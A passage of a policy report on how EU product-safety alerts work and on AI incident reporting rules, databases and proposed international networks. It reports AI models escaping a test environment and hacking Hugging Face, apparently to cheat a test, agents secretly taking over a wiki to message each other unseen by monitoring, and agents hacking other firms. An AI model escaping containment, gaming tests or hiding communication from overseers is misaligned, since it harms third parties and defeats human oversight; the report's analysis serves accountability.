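Several groups want something similar for product safety. BEUC (2026) asks for coordinated investigations, shared corrective measures, and centralised enforcement in EU-wide cases. It considers dialogue with traders not enough without a deterrent. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, calls for "a reinforced European enforcement capacity" to deal with cross-border risks. Anna Cavazzini, who chairs the European Parliament's committee on consumer protection,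 told Soares that the Commission should be able even to ban business models that ignore the rules.

In October 2026 TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, went further and urged the EU to turn the Commission's idea of a European market surveillance agency into an "EU Product Compliance Agency". It argues that Europe has largely harmonised its product requirements but still applies and enforces them very differently. The differences between countries in Safety Gate support this view. But the association's members earn their living from testing and certification, so they have an interest in stricter and more uniform checks.

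The argument for national enforcement is that officials need to visit shops, speak the local language and know which importer supplies the market stalls. Some problem sellers are also small businesses rather than large platforms. Catalina Goanta, an associate professor at Utrecht University, described to Soares how young people in the Netherlands set up online shops that pass orders on to a distant supplier, with little idea of their legal duties. A Dutch official can find and advise them more easily than an agency in another country could. The 2017 evaluation named firms' ignorance of the rules as an important cause of unsafe or non-compliant products, and a fine from Brussels is poorly suited to fixing that.

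Another problem with centralising enforcement is that the agency would still learn of most dangerous products from national inspectors, and governments might cut those inspectors' budgets once the agency seemed to be responsible. The countries that file almost no alerts would then leave an even bigger gap in detection. Belgium's high rank in the food alert network suggests that EU law could instead require national authorities to carry out a minimum number of checks.

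Supporters and opponents of centralisation are partly arguing about different products. Thirty separate searches are wasteful for an offer on a marketplace that serves all of Europe, and one binding order would be better. But a central body could add little beyond the alert itself for a lamp in a village shop. The evidence on follow-ups supports centralisation only for marketplace offers, and even there it shows that the present arrangement works badly without showing that an agency would work well.

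Funding may matter as much as who enforces the rules. Alleweldt and colleagues estimate that the 27 EU states spend about 122 million euros a year on staff for market surveillance of consumer products without specific EU rules. All other costs, including tests, come to at most 0.34% of staff costs, or roughly 400,000 euros. An agency with the same budget would have to choose between inspectors and laboratory tests, as the national authorities do.

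### The draft European Product Act

The Commission plans to settle some of this in a European Product Act, which would combine its reviews of the general framework for EU product rules, market surveillance and technical standards. It had planned to present the law on 6 October but had not done so by 25 November 2026, and Soares describes the law as delayed. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from a leaked draft, which may change before the Commission adopts it.

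Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) describes a draft with centralised enforcement, liability for online marketplaces and a fee to pay for market surveillance. According to Tanti's *Online shopping shake-up* (2026), a company in the EU would have to take legal responsibility for each imported product. Marketplaces would have to check that a product has a digital passport detailing its identity and compliance, or another record naming the manufacturer. Once an authority or anyone else notified them of an illegal product, they would have to remove it and stop it from reappearing. Marketplaces that failed to do so would themselves become liable in some circumstances.

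The duty to stop products from reappearing would improve follow-up the most. BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* criticises the current system, in which authorities depend on "largely reactive, notice-based mechanisms" and the law treats platforms as mere intermediaries. Under the draft, one notice could have a lasting effect, and marketplaces would have to deal with much of what the webcrawler finds. How well this works would depend on whether marketplaces can recognise a product relisted with a new name and photograph. The digital passport might help, if sellers don't invent the details.

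The fee could ease the shortage of money. Importers would pay an amount linked to the estimated cost of surveillance, with a lower rate for bulk shipments than for single parcels. Almost six billion low-value items came directly into the EU in 2025, so charging two cents on each would raise about 120 million euros, nearly as much as the staff costs that Alleweldt and colleagues estimated. Importers would probably pass most of the cost on to shoppers. The draft also includes new digital tools to help customs officers spot non-compliant imports (Kroet, 2026, *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*).

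Governments and industry want changes too, though not necessarily the same ones. In May 2026, a group of member states asked for a single proposal covering product rules and market surveillance, with standards handled separately, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, says the surveillance system "is still not working as it should".

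The reported provisions deal mainly with sellers, marketplaces and customs, and none would restore the market-search deadline that lapsed in December 2024. The missing deadline would matter less for goods sold online if the Commission could act directly against marketplaces. For products in ordinary shops, the warning's effect would still depend on whether each of the thirty countries chose to look for them.

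## What AI incident rules and databases report, and what reaches other countries

Safety Gate alerts begin with an authority that has acted against a product. Most AI incident laws instead require a provider that learns of serious harm to tell a regulator within a set number of days. A country with few inspectors can therefore still receive reports, but its regulator hears only about what the provider has noticed and judges serious enough to report.

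| Rule | Who reports what | First recipient | Time limit | Must it reach another country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems: serious incidents | Authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | The authority must tell the Commission; the rest is unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models: serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | National authorities "as appropriate" |
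| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models: safety incidents | State government | 72 hours | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products: exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | National cybersecurity response team | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later | Yes, EU countries where the product is available |

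The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes a system as high-risk if companies or governments use it in a sensitive field such as hiring, credit or policing, or as a safety component of a regulated product. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. "Frontier" models are the most powerful ones, which the two American laws define mainly by the computing power used to train them.

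California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027. California may pass reports to the US federal government but has no duty to tell other countries. If one faulty model hurt people in both California and Portugal, its developer might have to report the event twice, under different definitions and deadlines, and neither regulator would have to contact the other.

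### Reporting under Article 73

Under the AI Act, an incident is "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The original text of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It must report no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. It seems odd to allow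 more time for a death than for a failed power grid, although the provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a link to its system.

These deadlines start much earlier than Safety Gate's, which start only after a ban or other measure. But regulators can't easily check when a provider learned of the harm, because the proof may exist only in its internal messages.

A provider may also send an incomplete report and complete it later. Once it has reported, it must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Product law would benefit from a similar rule, since a marketplace that deletes a listing may also delete an inspector's best evidence. The loss of evidence would be worse with AI, because a provider could remove a fault from every copy of a system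 overnight.

The authority that receives the report then has seven days to take appropriate measures. This is less time than companies normally get to respond under Regulation 2019/1020, the European Union's general law on market surveillance, which gives them at least ten working days (about two weeks) before an authority acts against them. To meet the seven-day limit, an authority would usually have to rely on the exception for urgent cases, and a provider could then argue in court that the case was not urgent.

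Some AI incidents will not be reported under Article 73 of the AI Act. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The provider reports a death through the separate system for medical devices. The same limit applies to certain other high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent duties under EU law. An authority that wanted to know how often a particular model had contributed to a death might therefore need to search several databases.

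The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, which it describes as a way to help providers prepare (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz criticise the draft in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026) for assuming that one system causes one event. They cite pricing algorithms in the German fuel market that reacted to each other until prices rose, without anyone coordinating them. They also describe a cyberattack in which attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude, so no single task would have been clearly reportable.

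The criticism seems right about causes, but better guidance would not make the fuel prices reportable. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and software that sets petrol prices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Fernández Ashman and her co-authors also object that the draft has no structured route for reports from users, researchers or whistleblowers. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, opened a tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. But the tool is for reporting breaches of the Act, so it isn't meant for harm caused by a system that complies with it.

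### Would an AI incident travel through Safety Gate?

The last paragraph of Article 73 of the AI Act appears to link incident reporting directly to Safety Gate. It requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, under Article 20 of Regulation 2019/1020. Article 20 requires authorities to use RAPEX, Safety Gate's old name, and the AI Act extends the word "product" in that regulation to AI systems.

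However, Article 20 is about measures. It applies when an authority bans, withdraws or recalls a product that poses a serious risk and the reasons or effects reach beyond the authority's own country. It also applies when a company takes a voluntary measure against such a product. The notification has to describe the product, its supply chain, the risk, and the nature and duration of the measure. An authority that has received an incident report but not yet acted on it has no measure to describe.

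Lawyers could read the two provisions in two ways. On a broad reading, every serious AI incident enters Safety Gate, and the Commission passes it to all other countries. Article 73 supports this reading because it includes incidents on which the authorities have taken no action. On a narrow reading, only incidents that lead to a measure go through Safety Gate, and the rest go only to the Commission. In favour of the narrow reading, Article 73 names only the Commission as a recipient, and Safety Gate has no alert type for an event without at least a planned measure. Safety Gate is also built around hazards such as choking and fire, so an alert about a hiring system that rejects qualified women would be hard to write.

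The difference affects speed. Suppose a provider learns on day 0 that its system has seriously injured someone in Finland, and everyone takes as long as the law allows. Suppose also that Safety Gate's deadlines of four working days apply, each counted as six calendar days.

| Event | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reports to the Finnish authority | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| Finland notifies the Commission through Safety Gate | Day 21 | Day 28 |
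| Finnish authority takes a measure | Day 22 | Day 22 |
| Other countries receive the warning | Day 27 | Day 34 |

On the narrow reading, other countries would get no alert if Finland took no measure. Both routes are still much faster than the 70 days in the phone charger example, but that count began when an inspector bought the charger, while the AI count begins when the provider already knows that someone has been hurt.

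Authorities also share a separate database for market surveillance in general, which Regulation 2019/1020 requires. After an in-depth check of a product, an authority must enter its measures, its test reports, the company's corrective action and any readily available reports of injuries. Every national authority can read these entries but, unlike with alerts, none has to.

The regulation has stronger tools for a country that already knows what it is looking for. For example, a Finnish authority that cannot get information from a provider based in Ireland can ask the Irish authority, which normally has 30 days to supply it. It can also ask the Irish authority to act against the provider. The Irish authority may refuse if the request would seriously disrupt its work, so a country that hosts many AI companies might have grounds to refuse often.

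The regulation also lets the Commission exchange information with countries outside the EU by agreement, on terms much like the GPSR's. It lists test results, risk assessment methods and coordinated recalls as examples of what an agreement could cover. The list is open-ended, so an agreement could probably cover AI incident reports too.

The Commission's yearly figures sort Safety Gate alerts by product type and hazard, so an alert about a doll whose built-in chatbot gave a child dangerous advice would probably appear under toys. Counting the alerts that already concern the behaviour of an AI system would require reading the risk descriptions one by one.

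### What the Digital Omnibus postponed and moved

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The text published by the Council of the EU postpones the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

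Article 73 is in a different chapter of the AI Act, and the recital that explains the postponement does not mention the article. The reporting duty could therefore have started in August 2026 as planned, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Providers will probably have little or nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027.

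The Omnibus also changes who receives some incident reports. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Providers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents directly to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

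For these systems, a warning no longer has to pass from Finland to Portugal before anyone can act on it for the whole EU. A single office would see reports from all 27 states and could notice the same fault in several of them. Supporters of central enforcement want this arrangement for products on large marketplaces.

Reports on the same model could still end up in different places. If a company builds a recruitment assistant on its own model and the assistant discriminates against applicants, the report goes to the AI Office. If another firm's recruitment tool uses the same model and also discriminates, that firm reports to the national authority where the harm occurred. Someone could notice that both tools run on the same model only if both reports name it.

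Machinery also moves out of the main part of the Act. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, reflecting Article 73 among others, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A self-steering brush cutter would then be subject to reporting duties in machinery law, separate from those for other high-risk AI.

### The first reports on general-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reporting an incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to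 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

In July 2026, AI models at OpenAI escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office about the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

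Article 55's reporting duty may not cover incidents involving unreleased models, because it applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI attributed the break-in chiefly to an internal research model that it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, the incidents that other governments would most want to hear about could fall outside the duty. Consumer products have no close equivalent, because a charger that never leaves the factory cannot start a fire in a customer's home.

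The wiki case began in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) took over a disused German-language wiki for two months. They wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

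OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the law requires a report "without undue delay". OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Neither limit clearly applies, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage.

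The wiki case is an example of underreporting that no deadline could prevent, because neither OpenAI nor the AI Office spotted what OpenAI's agents were doing. A deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of a problem is useless while the provider's own monitoring misses it. Safety Gate relies on inspectors, who miss most dangerous products but have no stake in them.

Regulators have begun to seek information beyond the incident reports they receive. The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, after both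 companies' agents hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in such cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. One would expect an incident report to include these basic facts. The Commission may only have wanted to check them, but its questions suggest that it could not yet tell from the reports how many incidents there had been or which member states to warn.

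### Voluntary channels between governments

Outside the EU, governments share AI incidents mainly through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Its common reporting framework sets out shared fields for describing an incident, and its AI Incidents Monitor is a public database. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), aims to match the OECD's approach "wherever possible".

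Common fields would help identify AI systems, since reports from Japan and France could describe the same system in the same way. But the OECD framework is voluntary, so no government has to send reports. Safety Gate's experience also suggests that a common form would not guarantee complete reports, because authorities have left brand fields blank despite its list of required details.

National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have an international network too. Its members mainly work together on testing and measuring AI systems, and it cannot require anyone to report an incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has called for closer cooperation among these organisations.

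Several governments want firmer arrangements. Finland and Norway lead an initiative to create an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU supports it. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur.

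On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents, and that Britain would seek it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact is still a proposal, so it does not oblige any government to tell another about an incident.

An agreement without the United States would leave a large gap, because several leading AI providers are American. The US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and EU officials hope this makes a deal more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects a deal to take time.

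### What the public databases contain

People looking for AI incidents today will mostly find news reports. The OECD's monitor collects news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Its entries on the Hugging Face break-in show how well this works.

The monitor has at least three entries for that event. In the entry from 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and nobody stole customer data. The entry from 28 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), adds four platforms and mentions the removal of data. It identifies the system as ChatGPT, while the earlier entry names the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The third entry, from 23 August, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026),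 covers a state investigation in the US.

The entries may all accurately summarize what journalists knew at the time, and the later ones add useful detail. But a researcher who counts entries would count this event three times, and one who searches for "GPT-5.6 Sol" might miss the entry on ChatGPT. Safety Gate's rule against duplicate alerts is meant to prevent this. A database built from news articles has no authority that could decide which articles describe the same event.

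Reliance on the news also skews which incidents the databases include. A rogue AI agent that breaks into a well-known company makes headlines in many countries, while a benefits office whose software wrongly rejects one claimant in fifty probably does not. The number of entries on a type of harm may depend more on what interests journalists than on how common the harm is.

The AI Incident Database is older and has human editors. Sean McGregor began work on it in 2018, inspired by how aviation learns from accidents, and hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. McGregor (2026) admits in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that, after eight years, this has not happened as he hoped.

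He attributes companies' silence mainly to fear of lawsuits, in which claimants' lawyers can demand written records of harm. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar cases awaited the outcome. Companies keep complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, but they avoid calling these "incidents". These files are probably the largest store of AI incidents missing from the public databases.

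His explanation fits what product safety officials report about liability in Poland and Germany. It also means that voluntary sharing is unlikely to improve much while courts are extending product liability to software. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing may reduce companies' fear of regulators, but does not stop a private claimant from using the facts in the report. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make products safer, but it would keep the incidents inside the company, where foreign regulators could not learn from them.

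According to McGregor, governments face a different obstacle. Collecting data on harm is contentious because it can increase the liability of powerful firms, whereas officials have shared data on computer security for decades and companies generally accept it. He recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and extend the system later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

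Nobody knows how many incidents the databases miss. Product safety has an independent check, because a consumer group can buy chargers and test them without asking anyone. Outsiders can test a public chatbot too, but not a hospital's triage software or a model that its developer has never released. The best available check would be for regulators to compare the confidential reports they hold with the public entries.

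### The closest precedent, in software security

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products, has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break into software or a device.

*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the reporting steps for manufacturers. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and general information with a first assessment within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour report for a severe incident.

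The manufacturer files the report through a single platform. The report goes first to one national response team, usually in the country where the company has its main establishment, and then to ENISA and the teams in other EU countries where the product is available. The factsheet describes this second step both as automatic and as something the first team does "without delay", so it is unclear whether an official has to approve each transfer.

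This design avoids several of Safety Gate's weaknesses. The reporting deadline runs from awareness, without waiting for a ban. The warning goes to countries where the product is available, even if no authority has taken a measure. A warning about an exploited flaw should reach other countries within days, whereas in the example of the Finnish injury they would wait until day 27 or day 34.

The drawback is that early warnings can be dangerous. Anyone who reads a report on an unrepaired flaw can learn how to break in, and more than two dozen offices might hold that report. The rules therefore allow a delay in exceptional circumstances before the report is passed on. Some AI incident reports would raise the same concern, such as one describing a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a weapon.

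This duty can cover AI products when the problem is a security problem. But a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, or a hiring tool that discriminates, has no vulnerability in this sense. Reports of AI security problems can now reach other European countries faster than reports of AI injuries.

The platform is too new to have figures on how countries respond. The closest evidence comes from the EU's vulnerability database, which ENISA runs under an earlier law. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (Ruohonen, 2026) examined its entries around the end of 2025. National response teams and ENISA had coordinated disclosure between the finder and the manufacturer for 1,291 of the vulnerabilities.

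Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, had handled more of them than all other European authorities combined. Poland came second, Finland and Slovakia had handled a few, and the other countries had handled none. ENISA's share was about 2.1%. The work was far more concentrated than in Safety Gate, where Italy sent a quarter of the alerts in 2025.

Spain's lead is also surprising because it seems to have sent only a handful of Safety Gate alerts in 2023. Like Belgium's high rank in the food network, it suggests that a country's activity depends more on the particular office and its rules than on any national willingness to warn others. A country's record in an older system would therefore be a poor guide to how much it will report to an AI network.

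The Spanish figure partly reflects where researchers choose to send their findings, because reporting an ordinary vulnerability is voluntary. One active programme in a single office can also produce hundreds of entries. The imbalance may shrink as other teams start work, since European coordination began to appear in the database only in late 2024 and has grown quickly since then.

The database also held 1,510 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, none of which the European authorities had coordinated. Many had been registered by software companies such as Microsoft, or by MITRE, an American non-profit that helps run the global catalogue of vulnerabilities. European authorities thus contributed almost nothing of their own on the most urgent flaws, though they could read about them in a shared catalogue.

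Ruohonen thinks the new reporting platform may change this. The reporting duty that began in September falls on manufacturers, so the next count could be very different even if national authorities do no more than they do now.

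## How an AI incident network could be built to avoid the same failures

Europe's new platform for software flaws covers only security problems. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that nobody had yet developed a compulsory, international, AI-specific mechanism for cases where AI injures or mistreats people. Several researchers have proposed designs for one, and the United States and China have agreed to set up their own channel.

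### The main proposals

An official who learns of an AI incident must decide whether it concerns anyone abroad. Gomez and colleagues offer a flowchart for that decision. They began with 27 possible criteria, taken from AI laws, incident databases and the rules for areas such as disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and finance, and reduced them to eight.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
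| Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Go on | Discard |
| Does the network cover this type of system? | Go on | Discard |
| Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? | Escalate | Go on |
| Is the incident part of a pattern? | Assess the whole cluster together | Assess it alone |
| Has the harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Go on |
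| Do other countries need to help contain the incident or respond to its spread? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Go on |
| Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate | Go on |
| Did a near miss reveal a fault that other systems may share? | Alert | Discard |

"Escalate" means calling for an international response, "alert" means sending information or offering help, and "discard" means leaving the incident to the country where it happened. The question about weapons, stolen weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and lost control applies even without proof of harm. A developer may notice a theft but can't see what the thief then does with the model.

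Gomez and colleagues put ten past incidents through the flowchart, which classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers took less than three minutes to get into a database with about 1.5 million access tokens. They reported it before anyone was known to have misused the tokens, so it qualified only under the flowchart's question about near misses.

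A harder case was Grok, a chatbot that produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In one passage, Gomez and colleagues say the incident qualified under the severity question, because that question applied to all the images together. In another, they rate the severity at only level 3 and say the incident qualified under the question about spread across borders. If the test's designers can reach both results, officials in different countries probably will too.

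Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied how nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and medicines, collect reports. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- whether it exists for learning or for holding companies to account
- who sends and receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
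- whether it includes hazards and near misses or only actual harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

Few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine has little reason to report its mistakes voluntarily. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a country may need more than one system.

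*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also proposes several reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations and individuals could report voluntarily, and the public would have a simple way to report harm. In this "federated" system, one authority would set a minimum list of data and each agency would adapt the rest to its own field. An independent board would investigate the worst cases. The proposal is for the United States, but a common minimum could also suit countries whose laws differ.

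An undated memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, has the narrower aim of stopping one government from mistaking the other's AI accident for an attack. Each government would report within 48 hours any incident that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost over $200,000 or disrupted critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The report would describe the model, the failure, its effects and whether the developer had contained it. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, and developers from both countries would review the reports together.

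The US and China have since agreed on part of this. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the AI channel, but the quoted passages do not name a threshold, a deadline or an office to run it. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as a plan (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*).

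### Countries that report nothing

Greece issued no alerts in 2025, which could mean that inspectors found no dangerous products or that they found some and did not report them. An AI network could reduce this ambiguity by requiring every member to file a quarterly report, even if it had no incidents to share. Each authority would state how many incident reports it had received and investigated, which systems it had tested and which foreign warnings it had acted on.

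This would take little work, since thirty members would send 120 short forms a year between them. Clinics in polio surveillance programmes do something similar when they file a "zero report" for a week without suspected cases. We are only inferring that it would also work for AI regulators.

The best objection is that an authority could truthfully report no incidents because it never looked for any. Participants at a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries warned that purely compulsory systems can produce poor reports that organisations file only to comply (The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*). Some governments would also have little to count. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, impose no duty to report serious incidents caused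 by general-purpose AI.

The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national reporting system before it can join the agency's international one. The same rule would keep countries with nothing to contribute out of an AI network. But it would also exclude the countries that need warnings most, because those least able to detect an AI failure are often the least able to cope with one. It might be better to let them receive warnings while they build a reporting system.

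Independent checks would make the zeros more credible. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support independent incident databases and use them to check what industry reports. The overlap between two lists can even give a rough estimate of what both have missed:

*estimated total = incidents on list A × incidents on list B ÷ incidents on both lists*

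Suppose a regulator has recorded 40 incidents for a year, an independent database has recorded 30 for the same country and year, and 12 are in both. The regulator knew about 12 of the database's 30, or 40%. If it knew about the same share of all incidents, its 40 records imply a total of about 100.

Ecologists use this calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the lists are independent, which they rarely are. Well-publicised cases tend to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. The public databases also depend heavily on English-language news, so the estimate would be least reliable for countries where the press publishes in other languages.

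American aviation has come close to this kind of check. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

A simpler check is whether an authority has ever handled a case. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national policies, distinguishes between having a reporting channel and a legal duty, and having published official records of specific incidents since 2024. A country could have the channel and the law but no such records.

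### Systems that nobody can identify

Many product alerts were hard to use because they lacked a brand or a model number, and AI incident records have a similar gap. Gomez and colleagues point out that investigators can link a medicine's side effect to a particular batch, whereas AI incident records usually stop at the equivalent of "a medicine caused harm". Even when the developer is known, the record rarely identifies the model version.

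A network could require every warning to name the provider, the model version and the deployment, meaning the service the model runs in and the company that operates it. Existing forms cover parts of this. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), the European Commission's template focuses on identifiers such as a database number and the software version, while the OECD's collects more information about how people use the system. The network would need both kinds of information.

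Companies would bear most of the burden. When several firms contribute to one service, their contracts typically stop them from seeing each other's data, so none of them can tell where a fault began. A law would have to override those clauses when firms report to regulators, and companies would worry about leaks of commercial secrets.

A version number identifies less than a barcode does, because two services can run the same model with different instructions, documents and tools, and only one of them may be dangerous. Unrelated models can also share a fault, such as flattering users until they believe something false, and a search for one model's version number would miss the others. The warning should therefore also describe the dangerous behaviour precisely enough for a foreign tester to try to reproduce it.

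Medicine regulators have successfully traced medicines by batch, while Safety Gate's compulsory fields have had mixed results. An AI network could accept "unknown" from an authority but require the provider to supply the missing detail within a day. This rule is an inference from Safety Gate's gaps.

### Deadlines that start too late

Safety Gate's deadlines start when an authority takes a measure, after weeks of tests and hearings. An AI network could instead count its deadlines from detection and require a provisional notice, which the sender would later complete or withdraw.

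Under the International Health Regulations, a country can notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak before it has confirmed the cause. Wei and Heim think reporting in stages would suit severe AI incidents, because governments could decide whether to respond while the company is still investigating. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests reporting deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

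The detection date should be one that an outsider can check, such as the day an authority received a hospital's report or the day a provider logged the first complaint. Internal alarms alone would not be enough. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

An early notice will sometimes be wrong, so officials and companies need legal protection when they warn others in good faith. The best-known model is the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs the system because NASA does not regulate airlines. Staff remove identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use a report to punish anyone.

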